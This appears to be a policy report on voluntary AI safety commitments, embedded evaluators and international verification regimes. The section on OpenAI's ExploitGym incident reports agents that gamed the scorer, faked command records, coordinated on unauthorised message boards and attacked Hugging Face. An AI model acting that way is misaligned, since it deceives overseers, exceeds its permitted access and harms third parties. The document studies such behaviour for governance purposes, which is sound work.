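*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) assesses how well companies kept an earlier set of eight commitments, which the Biden administration secured in 2023. Sixteen companies had signed by the summer of 2024. The paper scores them on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric for each commitment.

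OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, while the average was a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that contain a trained model, against theft. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in this area.

The study measured disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would get the same zero as a company with no security. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Apple also signed a year after the first companies, and some signatories don't train frontier models. A high score doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers had no inside access to check a company's statements against its practice.

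The study's firmer finding is that the public could not tell whether the companies had kept their word. Wang and colleagues found that the commitments were often too vague to determine what would satisfy them, and that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor them. Three years later the White House made much the same mistake. The Accord improves on the earlier commitments by having an outside auditor, but it does not require the auditor to tell anybody outside the company.

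The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, graded companies more broadly. Its expert panel assessed seven developers in July 2025. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of human-level AI. The grades reflect the judgement of panellists the institute chose, and they are little evidence of how companies behaved at the end of 2026. They also have the same weakness as the White House study, because the graders relied mostly on public documents and whatever the companies chose to tell them.

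### What outsiders found at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three researchers much greater access, letting Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine records of the agents that had attacked Hugging Face. The three published the results in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarised them in a post of the same name.

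OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must hack a program to obtain a hidden code, or "flag". Some of the tasks were impossible to do legitimately. On 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was one of these and set up a message board on an internal server. Within hours, more than 50 other agents were posting on it. The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, which let them cheat on any task. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they spent days trying to make it look legitimate.

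About 1,200 agents took part. Some recruited "sacrificial" agents, which would end their own runs early to reveal how the scorer worked. Others learned to fake records, so that an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Greenblatt reports at least 96 transcripts with deliberately false output, more than 7% of those the team had, though the examples the researchers saw were easy-to-spot trial runs. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

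OpenAI had said in July that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to the test. The investigators read the agents' written reasoning and found that stealing solutions was a less common motive than learning how the scorer worked in order to trick it, which was the most common. They also found that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. These distinctions matter for preventing another attack, and an outsider probably could not have drawn them without the transcripts.

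However, OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the quality of the company's planned fixes. The Indian Express reported in *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that Buck Shlegeris, head of Redwood Research, said the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably more important than what his colleague had been allowed to study.

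The team also had little time. OpenAI first invited them for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in total, and they could read the logs only in its offices. Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" during those six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. If the investigation had ended after the first two days, its report would presumably have been wrong or incomplete on important points.

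The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and could not read them all, so they used AI models similar to those involved in the incident to do much of the reading. Wijk told reporters that these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' own justifications. This is a problem for all outside checking of AI, and more access will make it worse because there will be more to read. Evaluators need time and staff to check the AI's reading by hand.

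METR had already called for companies to log all serious incidents and for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst of them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted those researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, so that they could trace the bad behaviour to its cause. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model, which the company had shut down after the attack, and the causes of the behaviour were out of scope.

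OpenAI does not seem to have censored the report much. In a statement reposted by beSpacific (2026), the investigators said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they had marked. They took no payment, though OpenAI covered the cost of the AI models they used. METR also faces a subtler pressure because it needs companies to invite it back, and the report mentions the need for "strong working relationships with companies". This is not improper, but bank examiners don't face the same pressure because their access doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill.

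### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are supposed to overcome the limits of short visits, because they stay at the company and have much the same access as employees. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic's embedded evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and their training. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

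On 18 September Anthropic made an odd first choice of partner, the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The two companies already had a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

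On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, that frontier companies should not own or govern them, and that no payment should depend on their findings. Based on the reported facts, Accenture does not meet the first requirement. Anthropic itself rightly said that the money should in the long run come from "pooled or government sources".

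Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, have had office space at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams since mid-October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. METR uses its own funding and says it accepts none from AI companies or their executives. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

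METR still has no access to some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic worries the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but will generally try to share such details when there is a strong enough reason.

METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Reuters had earlier reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

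METR's terms are also unusual. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator, and METR is in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, began in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Readers therefore need to know the evaluator's tier to judge how independent an evaluation cited by Anthropic is.

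An earlier METR project at Anthropic suggests what such access can achieve. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR based the estimate on internal data and staff interviews, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Cotra, who was not one of the report's main researchers, concluded from it that Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. This was her personal reading, but no outsider could have checked a company against its own rules in this way from public documents alone.

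Anthropic redacted much of that report, including some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern about helping others go faster is serious, but it applies most strongly to the most alarming findings, so the public has to take METR's word for how worried to be.

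### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI took longer to act and offered less. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to a CNBC report, reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk, and Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to.

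On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
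- Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's publication terms are fairly good. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The terms are stricter for employee interviews. Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

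These projects are not what Altman promised, although the organisations are competent, their questions are worthwhile, and OpenAI had no legal duty to let them in. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

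OpenAI presented the four contracts as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, and plausibly they do. The Accord requires only an independent evaluator who assesses whether controls work. The contracts can therefore satisfy the Accord, which was the easier promise to keep, and still fall short of another promise OpenAI made 17 days earlier. OpenAI describes the contracts as a first phase and may yet expand them.

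### How bank supervision compares

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent. American regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. The physical arrangement is similar, but the legal one is very different because bank examiners work for a public agency. The bank can't choose them, limit their questions or dismiss them, and the agency can fine the bank, order it to change its practices or remove its managers. Fees on banks fund much of this supervision, but the agency collects them from the whole industry, so no examiner's salary depends on pleasing one bank.

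METR has none of these powers at Anthropic, and its team there has only six people. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, called the work a pilot and warned that the team could spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. But METR can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners must normally keep theirs secret. An evaluator that cannot give orders needs publicity, because embarrassment is the only penalty it can impose.

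Regulators with legal power can still fail to use it forcefully enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had issued 31 warnings that were still unresolved. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had seen the bank's weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. An AI regulator would therefore need people inside the companies, the power to act on what they find, and the willingness to use that power.

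### Speed, trial and competition

The best argument for voluntary measures is that they can start quickly. METR's staff were at work inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge. Australia, even after the Medicare breach, does not expect to have a bill until 2027. Models can improve within months, so a weak check now may be more useful than a strong one in two years.

Companies can also try out a rule before a legislature makes it compulsory. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a first-person essay explaining Anthropic's policy, describes the hope that voluntary practices would become a "floor" for regulation. Governments could more easily require a safeguard that many developers had already adopted. This has happened to some extent. Developers began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and two years later California required the largest ones to do so. Legislators have already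 learned from the trial of embedded evaluators to settle the scope of access and the rules on redaction in advance, since the companies and evaluators have argued over both.

Voluntary inspections can also be more technically detailed. Apollo and OpenAI could agree to examine particular training checkpoints and monitoring records, and change the plan if these turned out to be uninformative. A statute that listed these items would soon be out of date. But a law can make inspection compulsory and still leave the methods to experts.

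The main objection to voluntary commitments is that companies abandon them when competition makes them hard to keep. Anthropic's change of policy is the clearest evidence, because the company gave competition as the reason. OpenAI also revised its safety framework in April 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A policy like this in effect ties a company's standards to those of its least careful competitor.

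Competition can also encourage companies to adopt safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which good practice at one company attracts staff and puts pressure on the others. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but Altman did match the evaluator pledge almost immediately. Individual companies also held back training and releases in 2026, though no law required it.

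So far, competition has spread promises quickly but done much less to make companies keep them in full. Altman had a strong reason to match Amodei's announcement, which was front-page news, but much less reason to match the detailed terms that Anthropic and METR settled a month later. Job applicants and customers will notice whether a company has outside evaluators, but few will read the footnote on the scope of the evaluations.

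Amodei now wants American law to require embedded evaluators, as one of five principles for legislation. Competitors could then no longer gain an advantage by refusing them, and the law could let evaluators decide what to examine. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are currently due to end in the spring of 2027.

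## Designs for an international institution

Apollo and METR can inspect OpenAI only while OpenAI agrees to it. An international institution could hold a right of entry that no company could cancel, and the best-known proposal for such an institution came from an AI developer. Only governments can grant this right, and they would first have to agree on who joins, what the inspectors may see, and what happens to a country that keeps them out.

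### OpenAI's 2023 proposal

In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably one day need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a UN-linked body that checks whether countries are using nuclear material for peaceful purposes. The AI version would cover projects above a threshold of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, limit deployment, test whether developers met safety standards, and set security requirements.

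OpenAI expected companies to first voluntarily adopt some of the requirements the agency might later impose. Individual countries would then put those requirements into law, and the agency would come last. At the end of 2026, the world is somewhere between the voluntary and national stages. Developers have let in a few outside evaluators, and the EU and California have passed laws, but no one has an international right of inspection.

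The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Each country would still decide what an AI may say. OpenAI argued that the AI of 2023 did not need such oversight because its risks were comparable to those of other internet technologies. That comparison may have been fair at the time, but it is hard to apply to AI agents that break into a government's computers.

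The post is short and leaves out most of what a diplomat would ask about. It doesn't specify a number for the threshold, who would sit on the agency's board, how they would vote, whether military projects would count, or what would happen to a country that refused entry. OpenAI wanted "strong public oversight" but admitted it did not yet know how to design it.

Inspectors would also need technical standards that nobody yet knows how to write, as OpenAI called making superintelligence safe "an open research question". They could check that a developer had followed a procedure, but not that the procedure worked.

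### How the IAEA works

The IAEA, established in 1957, has two jobs that sometimes conflict. Its founding text, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book as *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), commits it both to spreading peaceful nuclear technology and to ensuring, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Its inspectors can enter a country only under an agreement with that country. Most of these agreements exist because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. The treaty also requires those states to accept the agency's checks, known as safeguards, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) explains.

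Safeguards start with the state declaring what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then verifies that the declaration is both correct and complete (UNIDIR, 2020). To check correctness, inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports, measure the material, and leave tamper-proof seals and cameras to cover the time between visits, according to the IAEA's overview.

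Checking completeness is much harder, because inspectors are looking for things the state has not declared. Routine inspections reach only certain points in declared facilities. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the agency was inspecting its declared sites. The agency responded in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site and take environmental samples elsewhere. They usually give 24 hours' notice of a site visit, but sometimes only two hours'. Laboratories can find traces of uranium and plutonium on a cloth wiped across a wall.

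An International Atomic Energy Agency inspector who finds a violation reports it to the director general, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The Board, which has 35 member states, tells the country to correct the violation and reports it to the UN Security Council. The agency's own penalties are mild. It can stop its assistance, ask for materials back and suspend the country's membership rights. Harsher penalties are up to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto them.

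The limits of this system became clear in September 2026, when the Board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reported that this was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, and that most observers saw it as symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, can block sanctions. The agency's accounting had worked fairly well until Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Before the attacks, the agency had calculated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, not far from the 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors have not had access to the key facilities since, and the fate of the stockpile is uncertain.

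The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same rules could require inspections in almost every country except the two where most frontier development happens. To oversee those two, it would need the power to inspect sites they had not offered, which the IAEA has never had over the recognised nuclear powers.

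The agency would need developers to provide chip declarations, records of training runs, and access to unreleased models. The companies could do so if their governments told them to. The strongest objection to the design is that those governments have no authority above them, and the IAEA's record gives little reason to think that an agency could make one of them comply.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

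The first plan for controlling nuclear technology would have applied even to the countries most advanced in it. In March 1946, a US government committee completed the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which drew on advice from a group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The report concluded that inspection would not be enough and proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take control of the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards. Nobody else would then have a lawful reason to run a dangerous plant, so inspectors who found one would not need to argue about its purpose.

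Bernard Baruch, a financier, took a revised version of the report to the UN on 14 June 1946 and told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history. Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union answered within days with a plan to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first.

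The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about who should give something up first, and both had reasonable fears. The essay *You need to know about the Baruch plan* describes the offer to Moscow as intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" that America would eventually give up its bombs. Washington feared that it would destroy its bombs and the Soviet Union would then refuse to let the inspectors in.

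Taking the steps in a better order might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call its failure "overdetermined". The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, mistrust had been growing since early 1945, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

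ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues in *Cold War to Code War* that the failure of the Baruch Plan shows countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be in humanity's interest. This is true but a bit too general, since well over a hundred countries later accepted nuclear inspectors. The Soviet Union refused to open itself to inspection while the United States kept its lead. China would probably refuse too if the United States asked it to open its data centres before American companies had limited their own training. An agreement would therefore have to proceed in small steps that both sides take together.

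The story is also encouraging, because Zaidi and Dafoe found that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when people are frightened enough. While the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, influential people in its government seriously considered handing it over.

### How chips differ from uranium

In OpenAI's analogy, compute takes the place of fissile material. Like fissile material, chips are physical, expensive and difficult to make. TSMC and ASML hold near-monopolies in their parts of the supply chain, and only three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors would probably find this industry easier to monitor than the world's uranium mines.

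A register of chips shows where they are but not what they are used for. A country needs a special plant to enrich a power station's uranium enough for a bomb. A data centre, by contrast, can switch from answering customers' questions to training a new model without any visible change. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the computing work as well as the hardware.

Model weights are harder to control than plutonium. Stocktaking should reveal stolen plutonium, but a thief can copy a model without removing the original, and there may already be thousands of copies. Each copy can run on far fewer chips than the developer needed for training. Controls on training can prevent a dangerous model from being created, but once it exists, inspectors would also have to police its everyday use, which is far more intrusive. Securing the weights is no longer possible if the developer has published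 them.

AI also differs from nuclear technology in who owns it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that states controlled and funded nuclear technology in its early decades, whereas private companies do most AI development and would continue whatever governments did. Private ownership need not prevent inspection, since many nuclear power stations are private and governments require their owners to let inspectors in. The IAEA's statute also forbids its staff to reveal industrial secrets, except as their duties to the agency require. However, a power company has little to lose if an inspector memorises the layout of its reactor, while an AI developer could lose much of its commercial advantage if an inspector remembered how it trained a model.

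The most damaging difference from nuclear weapons is that a given level of AI ability requires less and less compute. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, and physics limits how far that figure can fall. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. A compute threshold that covers every dangerous project this year may therefore miss most of them in three years.

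States may also find it harder to decide that they have enough AI capability. A country whose nuclear weapons would survive a first strike gains little from building more. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such plateau for AI, so a government that agrees to stop developing it gives up an advantage that might have kept growing.

### Verification through compute

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for chip-based verification. They divide verification into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips already under supervision, making sure new chips come under supervision, and finding hidden chips. They consider only whether each task is technically possible and leave law and politics aside.

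*Chip registries* are the most mature method. A registry would record every AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that companies document each transfer and that inspectors check that factories make no more chips than they declare. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work today because there are so few factories.

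Chips that people have already bought pose a problem. The research group Epoch AI counted about 20.2 million frontier AI chips and used public information to trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

*Data-centre inspection* is partly mature. Inspectors know how to use cameras and seals, and they can measure the power and network traffic of a group of chips from outside. They could also ask a developer to rerun part of a declared training run and check whether the results match. Nobody has yet shown at scale how to confirm what a large data centre is computing without seeing the owner's secrets. As a last resort, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off, which is reliable but would meet strong opposition from anyone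 using them.

*Power use* is a rough guide to where inspectors might find large numbers of AI chips. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit, draw about 10 megawatts day and night, which an electricity company will notice. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency miners also draw steady power, so electricity records can't confirm what a site contains. American officials identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some of them using up to 500 megawatts.

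*On-chip mechanisms* are the least mature. A chip might report its location, keep a record of its work that its owner can't alter, or stop working unless an authority renews its licence. These mechanisms would need fewer inspectors and reveal fewer secrets. But Scher and colleagues describe remote checks as early-stage, and expect that owners could evade them, for example by refusing software updates, if nobody knew where the chips were. The millions of chips already in use were also not designed to support these mechanisms.

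To see what inspectors would be looking for, suppose that a country wants to carry out a secret training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the threshold in the House bill to pause advanced AI. Each chip performs an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a plausible figure for an H100 that spends some of its time waiting for data. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000 chips

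If better methods make training ten times as efficient, the country can train the same model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the number of chips it needs falls to about 14,500.

| Gain in efficiency | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power | Could satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 145,000 | 145 megawatts | Yes, unless the country hides it very well |
| Tenfold | 14,500 | 14.5 megawatts | Probably, but it is close to the limit |
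| Hundredfold | 1,450 | 1.5 megawatts | Probably not |

The limit comes from cooling. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers that look odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 will fit in a shipping container. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better, but it included no data centres that somebody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out.

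If efficiency tripled each year, the number of chips the secret project needs would fall from 145,000 to 14,500 in a little over two years, and below 10,000 about four months later. A government could reduce the number further by training for 300 days, which would cut 14,500 chips to roughly 4,800. The million or so untraced chips would be enough for several such projects even without efficiency gains, although they presumably belong to many different owners.

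Frontier developers will also be using the better methods, so by then the secret model may be well behind the best public ones. It may no longer be dangerous if the original limit was meant to stop its owner from gaining a military lead, but a model that could help to design a virus is still dangerous when better models exist.

Even if inspectors know where every chip is, a country could still cheat openly. It could expel them, break the seals and finish the training run in the example in 100 days, or sooner if it had already started. The Security Council rarely settles anything serious that quickly, so the parties would need to agree in advance on how to respond.

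### Five other models

An agency of inspectors is only one option. The table compares five others.

| Model | Main function | Members | Enforcement | Place of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports on what AI can do and how risky it is | Experts nominated by many states | None | Supply evidence and some of the experts |
| Joint laboratory | Safety research on advanced models | States and developers willing to contribute | Controls only its own work | Partners that lend models and staff |
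| Standards body | Common tests and safety rules | States, possibly with companies and campaign groups | None, unless states adopt its rules | Help to draft, and may have a vote |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Checks each country's AI regulation | States | Bans on trade with uncertified countries | No seat, but they answer to a certified regulator |
| Treaty against superintelligence | Forbids the training and research that could lead to it | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | Inspections, export controls, sanctions and, at worst, sabotage or force | No seat; they must stop frontier work |

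*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the panel, the laboratory and the standards body. Three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one as an OpenAI contractor. Developers' staff were therefore helping to design institutions that might oversee their employers, although the paper openly discusses the weaknesses of each design.

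#### A scientific panel

Ho and colleagues model their panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments use as a common set of facts. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI. Such a panel can be useful even without power, because countries are unlikely to agree on limits while their experts disagree about whether there is any danger.

A recent IPCC assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. An AI panel would have much less research to draw on, and some of the most important evidence about the risks of advanced AI is in company logs. Climate scientists can measure the temperature without an oil company's permission, but an AI panel would have depended on OpenAI to learn what its agents had done to Medicare. This dependence on developers seems a more serious weakness than the politicisation that Ho and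 colleagues worry about, because even an impartial panel cannot assess evidence it has not seen. Developers would need to give the panel unpublished test results and incident reports, and governments would probably have to make them do it.

#### A joint laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, lets countries share equipment that none of them would want to pay for alone. Ho and colleagues propose a similar institution for AI safety, with its own compute, leading researchers, and access to companies' models. A more ambitious version would build the frontier models itself. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that major governments might set up such a project, which many existing efforts could join.

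The safety laboratory would need developers to lend it their models and some of their best people. Ho and colleagues worry that this would take safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful, but joint appointments could largely solve that. It is much harder to see why the companies would lend their models. CERN's members can share their discoveries easily because few have commercial or military value, while a frontier model may have both. The laboratory could do some of its work without the newest weights. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers can develop tests with the same kind of access that customers have, and can study the inner workings of older models. This work would still be valuable, but it would provide little oversight of the models that companies are building now.

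The larger version avoids this difficulty by replacing the companies, and it closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. If one project held all the frontier compute, any other large training run would be suspicious in itself. Whoever controlled the project would also have more power than any company has today.

#### A standards body

International standards already exist for managing AI, but few cover how to decide whether a frontier model is safe. The organisation that Ho and colleagues describe would write such standards, help governments apply them, and perhaps later monitor compliance. It would spare small countries from devising their own tests and developers from having to satisfy dozens of different ones.

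Developers would have to contribute engineers and testing methods, and be honest about which tests no longer work. The strongest objection is that international bodies often take years to agree on a standard, by which time the models it was written for will be obsolete. A small group of countries with frontier companies could work faster. Ho and colleagues warn that this might make it harder to bring in other countries later, since they would be asked to adopt rules they had no part in writing. For urgent dangers, a small group still seems the better choice, because a rule adopted too late wouldn't protect the excluded countries either.

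#### Certification of whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), proposes a plan for enforcing standards without sending inspectors into companies. An International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than firms or AI projects. To be certified, a country would have to adopt and enforce adequate AI regulation. Certified countries could then ban uncertified countries' goods if they contain AI or were made with it, and refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

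Similar arrangements work in other fields. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks how countries oversee their airlines, and other countries may refuse planes from a country with poor oversight. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, has persuaded many non-member countries to follow them. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests starting with a few major countries and relying on the trade rules to bring in the rest.

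Developers would mainly have to obey their national regulator and keep records of where their AI ends up. Those records would be difficult to keep. A customs officer can see where a plane comes from, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Governments could keep the import ban manageable by limiting it to AI services and products that run on those services.

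Countries also lack a common standard to certify against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that these jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in very different ways. Of the 17 that define which models their rules cover, only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The other 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. An organisation could accept these differences if it judged results rather than wording, but its members would first have to agree on what counts as a good result.

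The scheme's main weakness is its dependence on the United States. The threat of exclusion from trade works against countries that need the organisation's members more than the members need them. Without the United States, the organisation would have to threaten to cut itself off from most frontier AI and from Nvidia's chips, and the US government told the Security Council in September that it opposes a global regulatory scheme. With the United States as a member, the same threat would be powerful against almost every country except China. The design also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. This exclusion is probably necessary to get states to join, but it leaves some of the most dangerous uses outside the scheme.

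#### A treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone. Their 2025 draft treaty would stop anyone from building it until the risks are under control, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties for the same purpose, but is less detailed.

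One proposal would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, an openly available Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times that much compute. People could still use existing models.

Satellites would be useless for enforcing the limit, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only about 290 chips for 100 days at the chip speed in the worked example. The treaty would therefore ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, although they could pass the lower threshold in 18 days. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored chips, and on-chip mechanisms might later take over some of their work.

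An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the treaty. This arrangement reflects who has power and would let the parties adjust the thresholds quickly, but it would also put the two countries best able to break the treaty in charge of enforcing it. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions against a violator, and allow states to go as far as disrupting its AI projects. Such measures might stop a small country, but they could start a war if used against the United States or China. The treaty would therefore hold between those two only while both believed that superintelligence was more dangerous than the other cheating.

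The treaty would require developers to stop developing better models. Companies that have borrowed and spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that models would improve would have to rely on income from the ones they have. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not exist, and propose to build up to it through smaller steps, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

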